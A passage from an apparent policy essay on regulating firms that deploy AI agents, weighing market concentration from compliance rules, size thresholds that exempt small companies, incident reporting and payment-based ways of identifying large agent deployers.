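Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, websites still used 6% fewer suppliers and concentration was still 6.3% higher. Regulators did not impose major fines on the industry until late 2020, so stricter enforcement might have made the effects last longer. But the use of these suppliers had been growing for years, which could also explain the recovery. Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group to test which explanation was right.

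Large deployers of agents might behave like these websites. An insurer that had to answer to examiners might choose a well-known AI company with many audit reports over a start-up with a better product. A rule that applied only to insurers could therefore strengthen the largest AI suppliers. It could also leave more insurers dependent on the same model, and so more likely to fail at the same time.

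Compliance costs also take a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. The same $2.5 million a year is 0.0025% of revenue for a company with $100 billion and 0.5% for one with $500 million. A company just above the line would be in the worst position, because its smaller competitors would pay nothing and its largest ones would pay a negligible share of their revenue.

### The case for exempting small firms

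A size threshold prevents the most unfair result, in which a company with $5 million in revenue would have to spend half of it on the same oversight. Exempt small companies can keep competing with large ones, as the French firms with fewer than 50 workers did.

Exempt companies could still contribute information. Bommasani and colleagues suggest combining compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. They point out that reporting takes work only when an incident occurs, so it burdens a company much less than permanent supervision.

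Large companies' practices can also spread to small ones through shared suppliers. If a large insurer insists on complete logs, its software supplier has to build the feature only once and may offer it to every customer. Something similar happened with the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues cite a study by Peukert and others that found the law affected how websites treated American visitors, whom it does not protect. But a small insurer would benefit from better logs only if someone there had time to read them.

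All shops that accept payment cards are supposed to follow the same security standard, but how they are checked depends on how many transactions they handle. Those with more than six million Visa transactions a year need a formal annual assessment, while smaller ones can usually complete a questionnaire. Shops can't easily understate their size, because the card companies already count the transactions.

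Banks could count agents' payments in the same way if agents had to identify themselves when they paid. Banks would quickly find the insurer's claims agent, along with any small firm whose agents moved as much money. They would not find an agent that rejects job applicants, because a rejection involves no payment.
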